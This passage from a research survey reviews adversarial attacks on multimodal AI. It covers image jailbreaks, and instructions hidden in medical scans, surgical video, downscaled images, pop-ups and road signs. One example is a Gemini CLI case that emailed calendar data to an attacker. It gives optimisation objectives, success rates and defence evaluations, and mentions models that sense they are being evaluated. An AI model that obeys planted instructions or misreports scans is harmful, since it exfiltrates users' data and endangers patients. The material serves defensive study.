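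### Changing what a commercial model sees

Many later papers report successful transfer to commercial models, but most of them test something other than a jailbreak. The attacker picks a source image, such as a panda, and a target image, such as a dog, and tries to make the model describe the panda as a dog. The usual objective is to

minimise Σₘ Dₘ(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the source, t is the target, fₘ is one of several open vision encoders, and Dₘ measures how far apart that encoder places the two images. The attack uses no language model and no harmful text.

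Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, refine this method in three main ways. They match groups of image patches as well as whole images, and they loosen the matching for groups with no good counterpart in the target. They also vary the brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the change to the image depends less on the details of any one encoder. In their tests on open and commercial models, the attack outperformed earlier ones.

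*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. When an image of a waterbird was altered to be read as a pair of scissors, the descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These examples show that such attacks can work on deployed products, but not how often they succeed.

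*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested attacks on 1,000 pairs of images and counted an attack as successful only if the similarity score was at least 0.9 out of 1. The table compares its method, FRA-Attack, with two from 2025.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
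| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 1.3% | 4.0% |

Giving the models time to reason made little difference. FRA-Attack's success rate fell to 3.3% on GPT-5.4 but rose to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.6.

The threshold has a large effect on these figures. On Claude Opus 4.6, FRA-Attack's average similarity was 0.61, so many descriptions must have moved some way towards the target without counting as successes. The attacker's goal also affects the success rate. In one test in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), open models gave the attacker's chosen description 29.54% of the time, while attacks that only had to make the description wrong succeeded 63.99% of the time.

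Newer models may be harder to mislead. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both images and captions and asked models whether each pair matched. The small GPT-5 models resisted these alterations better than the small GPT-4.1 models.

### Unlocking forbidden content

An image that can change a model's description of what it sees can't necessarily make the model answer a forbidden request. Encoders trained on large collections of captioned photographs have all learned what dogs look like, so if several of them represent an altered image as similar to a dog, there is a fair chance that another will too. Compliance has no comparable appearance for encoders to learn. A jailbreak image has to stop the language model from refusing, and Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that its effect depends on details that differ from model to model.

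The two goals can overlap. Jain and colleagues describe an attack by Shayegani and colleagues that needs access only to the vision encoder. The attack optimises a harmless-looking image so that its vector is close to that of harmful content. It then pairs the image with a generic question, so that the model responds to the content the image imitates.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly for images that work across many forbidden requests. Its method, UltraBreak, uses one surrogate model and restricts the search, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. At each step, the program rotates, resizes and moves the pattern, so only features that survive these changes are useful. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discourages fine noise. The program also rewards answers close in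 meaning to the intended one instead of requiring exact words. The resulting patterns can contain recognisable shapes or letters and aren't meant to be invisible.

Cui and colleagues report that UltraBreak transferred better than earlier gradient-based attacks, which is evidence against the claim that image jailbreaks can't transfer. They tested it on six open models and three commercial ones: GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All three commercial models are small and inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading commercial model would resist. The requests used to build the image also contained wording that pushed the surrogate model to agree. To measure what the image adds, a tester would have to send the same wording with a blank image.

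Attackers can also jailbreak multimodal models without gradients. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance reported an average success rate of 95.48% on five widely used multimodal models in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026). A language model chooses three text strategies and three image strategies from a library of 30. A language model then writes the prompt, and an image generator makes the picture. The program keeps querying the target until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit, so the 95.48% is not a success rate per attempt. It also doesn't show how much the picture contributed.

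For an attacker who only wants forbidden answers from a commercial chatbot, this is probably easier than optimising pixels. Gradient-built images are more useful against open-weight models, or when someone else will upload the image and must not notice anything odd about it.

### Two causes in the 2026 survey

Jain and colleagues trace many attacks on multimodal models to weaknesses in reused encoders, since a change that misleads the encoder can mislead everything after it. This fits the attacks on descriptions well but explains jailbreak transfer less well, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that even models with the same encoder didn't share jailbreaks.

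The survey also points to uneven safety training, which is usually strongest for text. This helps explain why hand-made image prompts and spoken jailbreaks sometimes work where text fails. The white-box attack doesn't seem to depend on this unevenness, since it broke models with and without safety training in a similar number of steps. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, building a vision-language model can also weaken the refusals its language model had learned, so some open models may have had little protection left.

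Of the 65 works tabulated in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 58 use images or video, but only 9 use audio and only 4 specifically target video. The survey excluded papers without peer review, which removes much of the newest work. Attackers can alter sound waves by tiny amounts, as they can pixels, and researchers had built gradient attacks on speech recognisers years before multimodal chatbots existed. Testers of a voice assistant should therefore try gradient attacks too.

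### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training can make a vision encoder more robust, but it requires computing attacks throughout training and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects less as the permitted change to the image grows. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks that try to force a particular caption. They succeeded almost every time on LLaVA with its original encoder. Robust encoders such as FARE gave partial protection when the permitted change was small, but at a limit of 8/255 the attacks again largely succeeded. The paper's own training methods suppressed the attacks while keeping captions accurate.

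Certified defences are backed by a proof rather than by test results. Randomised smoothing, for example, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which provably stays the same under small enough changes to the input. The repeated runs take a lot of compute. Jain and colleagues add that the guarantees suit individual encoders, but that a whole system that writes open-ended text remains difficult to certify.

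Both approaches assume that the attacker makes small changes. This is reasonable if the attacker must hide them from an innocent user, but a user who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can upload an image of pure noise.

Developers can also clean images before the model receives them, which requires no retraining. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a clean version, at three noise levels. The table shows the share of MiniGPT-4's outputs that were toxic. With an ordinary image, the share was 34.8%.

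| Limit on the optimised image | No cleaning | After cleaning, best and worst noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 37.5% and 49.8% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 32.7% and 48.8% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% and 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 31.0% and 33.8% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that all three noise levels worked, but the image with the smallest changes kept most of its effect at two of them. No single level was best for every image, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which kind of image an attacker would send. The test images were also built without DiffPure in mind, and an attacker who knew about the cleaning could optimise an image to survive it. Cleaning also requires running an image generator on every upload and could blur details the user wants to ask about, such as small print.

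A guard classifier that checks the model's answers avoids much of this difficulty, though it has the drawbacks described earlier for text. It offers little protection against attacks that make the model misdescribe an image. If a model describes a photograph of a panda as showing a dog, the sentence is harmless, and a guard that receives only the text can't detect the error.

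## Instructions hidden in images that an AI assistant reads

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can make a model misdescribe a medical image without calculating any changes to its pixels. The researchers added a sentence to medical images telling the model to report a healthy organ, and the models often did. A false description does more damage when the image shows a tumour than when it shows an everyday object. This attack is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the instructions are in an image instead of a web page or document.

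### Cancer images with printed instructions

The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They were of six kinds, with three images of each: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images of the digestive tract, and images of stained tissue samples. Clusmann and colleagues asked four models to describe each image by filling in a template. They also tried Gemini 1.5, but its safeguards blocked radiology images.

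The researchers put the instruction in the typed prompt, on the image itself, or on another image sent just before it. The printed text was large and clear, very small, or dark grey on black, and a doctor could easily overlook the last two. A physician read each answer and recorded whether the model had missed the cancer. If the model said it was ignoring a finding because it had been instructed to, the attack counted as a failure. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer, averaged over all the ways of placing the instruction.

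| Model | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without the instruction and 89% with it, so the instruction made it miss about 86% of the cancers it would otherwise have reported. That share was also about 86% for Reka Core, and roughly half for the two Claude models.

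Making the text harder to see did little to weaken the attack on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Dark grey text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 missed 14% of the cancers with dark grey text and 69% with clear text, while Claude 3.5 missed 33% and 58%. But Claude 3 missed 35% with no instruction, so the 14% mainly reflects how much the results vary with so few images. The attack raised the miss rate for every kind of image, by an average that ranged from 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 for tissue samples, although most of the differences between image types were not statistically significant.

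These models were from 2024. A hospital would be unwise to rely on any system that misses a sixth or more of highly visible cancers even when nobody is attacking it. The attacker also needs a chance to alter the image. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals receive scans from outside practices on discs and through servers, and that a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor uploads.

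In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 surgical video clips. The tasks included spotting bleeding, finding polyps and checking for gauze left inside the patient. The table shows the share of correct answers when the researchers typed a misleading message into the prompt, put it on a single early frame, or displayed it throughout the clip.

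| Model | No attack | Typed | One early frame | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

The attack can also produce false alarms. When a caption falsely reported bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. A message falsely reporting no bleeding worked as well on o4-mini-high when it looked like ordinary device information as when it was conspicuous. Each of these results comes from only ten clips.

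### Data and orders in the same input

A model has to read the words in a photographed letter or a chart to explain it. When a doctor asks a model about a scan, nothing in the input reliably marks the scan as material to analyse and the question as an instruction to follow. The same problem arises with a help page that contains planted instructions. The model relies on learned tendencies about which text to follow, and an attacker can look for wording that exploits them.

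When an attacker hides instructions in an image, the user is the victim and has made a legitimate request, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The hidden instruction may also contain nothing that safety training covers. For example, medical assistants normally report when a liver looks healthy, and an instruction to do so is harmful only because the image shows a tumour. Clusmann and colleagues therefore argue that defences such as circuit breaking, which target harmful content like weapons instructions, give too little protection against these attacks.

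Printed instructions also differ from optimised images, which contain no readable words and often fail on models other than the one they were built for. An attacker can use printed instructions without access to a model's weights, and any model that reads well can read them. Improving a model's reading could therefore make it more vulnerable to these instructions, as improving its speech recognition might make it more vulnerable to spoken attacks.

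Separating instructions from data would not stop every attack of this kind. The surgical captions made a false claim about the patient rather than giving an instruction, and a model that never followed instructions in an image could still be misled by it. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict, and found that the captions made these judgements less accurate too. They conclude that the attack disrupts perception and doesn't merely override the final answer. That is plausible, but a model may also write its intermediate steps to fit an answer that the caption has already made likely. With the false caption present, reasoning in steps raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

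### When the model receives a different picture

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack that users would miss even if they checked an image for suspicious text before uploading it. Many products shrink large images before sending them to the model. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750, for example, leaves one pixel for every 16 in the original. Trail of Bits made images that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once shrunk.

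Trail of Bits demonstrated this attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The default settings for that connection approved every action without asking the user. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio kept showing the full-size image, so the user couldn't tell that the model had received a different version. Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible on each product but didn't measure how often it succeeds.

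The weakness is in the software around the model. Before chatbots, researchers used image scaling against computer-vision systems that required a fixed image size. A red team that sends images straight to the model would miss this weakness, as would a filter that scans the original upload. Other processing steps can also make the model's input differ from the upload. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) lists audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

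Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or show users exactly what the model will receive. A preview helps only if someone checks it, and people often use agents to avoid that kind of checking.

### When a followed instruction becomes an action

An agent is an AI system that can take actions such as clicking, typing or running programs. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond to planted instructions. They copied the look and basic functions of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger, and put malicious instructions in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. In each of the 306 test cases, the user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, while the planted instructions were for something like uploading a private file.

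The tests covered two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents work from screenshots and can control a computer's files and programs. Browser-use agents stay inside the browser but can also read a page's HTML, the code behind it. The table shows how often the agents completed the attacker's whole task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
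| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' lower rates to Anthropic's training and an extra layer of defence in its computer-use software. The comparison can't establish this, because the two kinds of agent faced different test cases and the browser agents could read the planted text in the HTML. On Messenger, Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable as a computer-use agent than as a browser agent.

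The user's request also affects how often an agent attempts the malicious task. In the email tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to messages, but only 16.67% of the time when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something fits into a job that already involves sending. A tester who used only summarising tasks would have thought this agent fairly safe.

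Getting a model to call a software tool is harder than getting it to click, because the model has to output the exact function name and arguments. In *Repeat-After-Me*, a paper published by Meta, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) did this with one line of text at the top of an otherwise normal image. The user's request was unrelated to the attacker's goal. To find an effective line, a language model proposed wordings and another model scored the target's responses. The program repeated this process, starting where possible from a library of earlier successes. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and over 47% on GPT-5.5. It also worked in cases where a similar adaptive attack through text had failed.

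Injections developed on a different model kept 43% to 46% of their original success rate when the researchers tried them on two commercial models. An attack that normally worked half the time would therefore work about 22% of the time on a model it was not developed on.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on the chat service Discord. An image from an untrusted user got the agent to overwrite a file of notes about its tools. The agent consults this file in future sessions, so a single image could later lead to stolen secrets or malicious code.

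According to IT-Online, the security company DeepKeep claimed in July 2026 to have discovered "a new class of visual prompt injection vulnerability", which it named InkJect. DeepKeep said that instructions hidden in images made models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out unauthorised actions. Clusmann et al. and Trail of Bits had already hidden instructions in images, so DeepKeep would have to show how its method differs and how often it works to support its claim of a new class.

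### Rates by surface and number of attempts

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results for different surfaces, the settings where an agent works, such as a code editor or a browser. The figures below cover planted instructions in general, not only those in images. An agent may encounter them as text, in a screenshot or both.

| Claude model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test | 1 | 4.7% |
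| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the last two rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

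Opus 4.6's vulnerability depended heavily on the attack surface. It resisted every attack in the coding environment, but most attacks in the graphical interface succeeded given enough tries. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, some scenarios must have been much harder than others. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight tries would give a success rate of 79%, but the attacks reached that level only after 200.

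Results also depend on how successes are counted. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser environments and reported a success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. The 1.4% is not directly comparable with the 63% in Gray Swan's test, because it is a share of individual attacks. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed in 76% of the environments. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weakest environments, but it must be well above 1.4% unless nearly all the successes came from those environments.

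Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and real attackers don't choose at random. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

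Tests of newer models may be harder to interpret. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. A model that recognises a mock website as a test might be more careful there than on a real one.

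### Filters and detectors

The text extraction that Derner and Batistič suggested for written-out requests should also catch plain commands, if the filter scans the same version of the image that the model receives. But many legitimate images contain text, including patient details on scans and readings on surgical displays. An attacker can also replace the words with pictures. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes how the company's red team conveyed commands with sequences of pictures, which models decoded like a rebus puzzle.

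*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as a message that the user's session had expired. The pop-up's button led to a malicious page or file, but its destination appeared only in the HTML. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed anything into a fake login page or granted a permission before the defence intervened.

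The researchers first used fixed pop-ups, then had a language model revise each one for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defence. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the revised, adaptive one. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on the browser agent and 92.0% on the computer-use agent.

| Defence | Browser agent | Computer-use agent |
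|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0%, 92.0% | 91.5%, 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots | 15.9%, 80.6% | 24.3%, 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4%, 74.1% | 60.9%, 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds examples of caution to the prompt | 90.9%, 95.2% | 36.9%, 69.8% |

SnapGuard lost its large apparent lead over the other defences once the attacker adapted. Its early success was partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders of the test screenshots set off. DeAction held up best on the browser agent, but it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

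Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and most of the attacks succeeded when no defence was in place. The results are therefore better evidence about the defences than about how often a leading commercial agent would fail. The successful pop-ups also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

Retraining the detector on these attacks cut the fixed attack's success rate to zero on both agents, but the detector then flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups on the browser agent and 38.9% on the computer-use agent. If one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, the browser version would stop that one and about 766 harmless ones. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues don't report a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so such an attack might defeat it too.

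### Warnings and training

Telling a model to be careful is easy but unreliable. Clusmann and colleagues added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, and the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8% to 27.8%. The reminder didn't protect the other three models, and neither did having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Cao and colleagues found that a warning in the system prompt lowered the attack success rate for some combinations of model and website and raised it for others.

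There is stronger evidence for training the model to resist injections. The attack success rate in Gray Swan's test fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in injection resistance than in any other area of agentic safety. Newer models aren't always more resistant, though. In *VPI-Bench*, Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable than the older Sonnet 3.5 on the three websites that used pop-ups. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve the injection problem.

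### Permissions and confirmation

Even if some injections will always work, a developer can limit what they achieve. An agent that cannot open private files cannot upload them, whatever instructions an image contains. Cao and colleagues propose that operating systems distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and apply stricter rules to the agent, but they didn't test this. The argument for such limits rests mainly on their design, because the operating system or network enforces them and an attacker can't bypass them by manipulating the model.

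Permission limits still leave room for harm. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that permission to connect to a website covers everything the agent might do there, not only what the developer intended. For example, if an assistant needs to be able to send email for its user, an attacker can use it to send email too.

Trail of Bits recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. In the calendar attack, a request to approve an email to an unknown address would have given the user a good chance to notice the attack, even though the instructions in the image were invisible. The request has to show what the action will actually do. Asking whether the agent may click "Continue" would be useless against the pop-ups with hidden destinations. Anthropic acknowledges in Exame's report that frequent requests also tire people, who then approve them with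 less attention. To ask less often, its coding agent works within limits on files and network connections that the user sets in advance.

Neither permissions nor confirmation would have helped the cancer patients, because the model could do harm without tools, just by writing that an organ looked healthy, which was within its job. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that a human expert check the result when a decision is critical. This works only if the expert examines the scan itself, since the model's report would not reveal the error.

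## Road signs read by a sign recogniser and by a vision-language model

Attacks on medical images and web pages reach a model through a file or a screen, but a car or a drone takes its own pictures of the street, where anyone can put up a sign. Road signs also allow a fairly direct comparison between a narrow system and a multimodal model, because both may have to react to them. A sign recogniser picks a label from its list, while a vision-language model reads the words and may act on them.

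### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made classifiers label a real stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting black and white stickers on it.

An attacker on the street has problems that an attacker with an image file doesn't have. The background of the picture is out of reach, and a camera may not register a tiny change in colour. Printers can't reproduce every colour. The sign also looks different from each distance and angle. Eykholt and colleagues therefore gave up on invisible changes and shaped theirs to look like graffiti, which most people ignore. Their program searches for a pattern δ that will

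minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*).

The last term averages the loss J over different pictures of the sign, written xᵢ. Some are real photographs taken at various distances, angles and light levels, and others are copies that the program has cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ moves and rotates the pattern to match the sign in each picture, and J is low when the classifier f gives the attacker's chosen label y\*. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 3.0 from the side, while another has 0.6 and 0.7. The averages are 1.55 and 0.65, so the program selects the second pattern, which works moderately well from both positions.

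The mask M is zero everywhere except where the stickers go. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours a printer can't produce. To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing only a few places. They then limited the mask to those places and ran the search again.

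The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN recognises 17 American signs and is 91% accurate. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and is 95.7% accurate. The laboratory tests used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, approached at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

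| Attack | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A picture counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen speed limit and had correctly labelled the unaltered sign from the same position. Because this rule is strict, the success rate can understate how often the classifier was wrong. In a similar attack on a right-turn sign, the success rate was 73.3%, but the classifier also mislabelled the sign in the four pictures that did not count as successes.

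The laboratory percentages come from only 15 pictures each, and some of the successes were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN's confidence was 37% for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign. The attack was white-box, and the researchers cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it had during the search. With partly random cropping, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label on LISA-CNN 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. On GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%.

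### From cropped pictures to whole scenes

A moving car's software needs a detector, which searches the whole scene for objects and labels each one, because no one is there to crop the pictures by hand. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, found the altered stop signs in Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos about as well as ordinary ones.

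*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) soon closed that gap by adapting the method to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, and some of the resulting posters also worked on Faster R-CNN. A separate sticker made YOLO v2 detect a stop sign where there was none, in 25% to 79% of frames depending on the video. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) likewise developed attacks that hide objects and attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. Both papers measured success as the share of video frames in which the detector was wrong. A driver or passenger would care more about whether the car misses the sign altogether, and the share of frames is a poor guide to that.

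### Published attacks on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS 2025, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in four production cars. The attacks included the 2018 version of Eykholt and colleagues' method designed for object detectors, not the original stickers for classifiers.

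The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In the other two, which both targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs, the attacks succeeded every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with 80% or more for the best stickers in the earlier laboratory tests.

Each combination had only three runs. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% (at 95% confidence), so the study can't show that any particular car is safe from any particular attack. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, which would be very unlikely if the attacks worked even one time in ten. The cars also drove at only 5 mph. A car approaching a sign at that speed takes about six times as many pictures of it as a car at 30 mph, so it has more chances to recognise the sign. Hiding attacks might do better at normal speeds.

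One reason for the low success rate may be that the attacks were optimised on academic models and had to transfer to the cars' own models, which manufacturers don't publish. Wang and colleagues point to another likely reason, a design they call spatial memorisation. Once a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, even if later frames don't show it. Three of the four cars did this, for as long as 60 seconds.

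### Why hiding a sign in most frames isn't enough

Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would classify a selection of frames and take a majority vote. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in each frame with probability 0.9, the car takes 20 frames, and the frames are independent. The attack would then win a majority vote more than 99.99% of the time. If the car remembers signs, a single correct detection is enough to defeat the attack, so the attack has to work in every frame. The probability of that is

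0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

An attack that works in 90% of frames would therefore hide the sign from the car on only about 12% of approaches. To succeed on half of all approaches, it would need to work in 96.6% of frames. Wang and colleagues propose a system-level measure for hiding attacks that multiplies per-frame success rates in the same way.

Real frames aren't independent. If the stickers work in one frame, they will probably work in the next, which is taken a fraction of a second later from almost the same angle and in the same light. How this changes the 12% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach depends on what makes the attack fail. Suppose the stickers fail in bad light, which occurs on one approach in ten, and work in every frame otherwise. The success rate is then 90% both per frame and per approach. Now suppose they fail only when the car is between 10 and 12 metres away, which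 accounts for 2 of the 20 frames. The rate per frame is still 90%, but the attack never hides the sign for a whole approach, because the car always passes through that range.

A tester therefore needs to know where an attack fails as well as how often. Frames taken from far away may matter less, because detectors are less reliable on signs that appear small and might miss even an unaltered one. A video with many distant frames could make an attack that hides signs seem more effective than it is.

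Memory instead helps attacks that create a false sign. Suppose the car stores a sign after a single detection, and a false sign has a 10% chance of fooling the detector in each of 20 independent frames. The car would store the false sign 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time. A manufacturer could require several detections in a row before the car stores a sign, but the car would respond later to real signs.

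### Signs that carry instructions

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on vision-language models that choose actions for vehicles and drones. The attacks place readable signs in the camera's view, which makes them another form of indirect prompt injection. The paper appeared at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure machine learning.

They tested three tasks:

- A drone has to make an emergency landing and chooses the safer of two rooftops. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded one.
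- DriveLM, a research driving agent, answers questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action. The attacker wants it to proceed or turn when it should brake for pedestrians or other vehicles.
- CloudTrack, a research tracking system, looks for a police car from a drone. The attacker puts a false label on an ordinary car.

Each task ran on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, an open-weight model. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the task and the system prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documentation often reveals such prompts or that they leak in other ways. The attacker also has pictures of the general scene, but not the exact picture the vehicle will take.

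Writing an instruction on a piece of card doesn't always work. In one of the paper's examples, DriveLM ignored a sign and stopped for pedestrians, but it obeyed a sign with the same wording in different colours. The researchers therefore searched for the wording and the appearance together. Their objective is to

maximise Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ].

Here Iᵢ is one of the known pictures, g adds a sign with wording and colours π, p is the system's own prompt, and f is the model. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer yᵢ and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the pictures in which the same sign works, much as Eykholt and colleagues averaged over photographs of a stop sign.

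There are too many possible signs to test them all. Even ten phrases, with any background colour and any letter colour, give 10 × 256⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, possible signs. The program first narrows the choice of phrases. A language model receives the task, the target's prompt and the attacker's aim, then proposes short phrases. The program adds each phrase to several pictures in plain, high-contrast colours, sends the pictures to the target, and returns the results to the language model before it makes the next proposal.

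The program then searches over phrases and colours with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradients. It generates signs at random, tests them, keeps the most successful, and makes similar signs more likely in the next round. If seven of the ten best signs have the same phrase, that phrase will come up much more often.

### Results in pictures, simulators and a small robot

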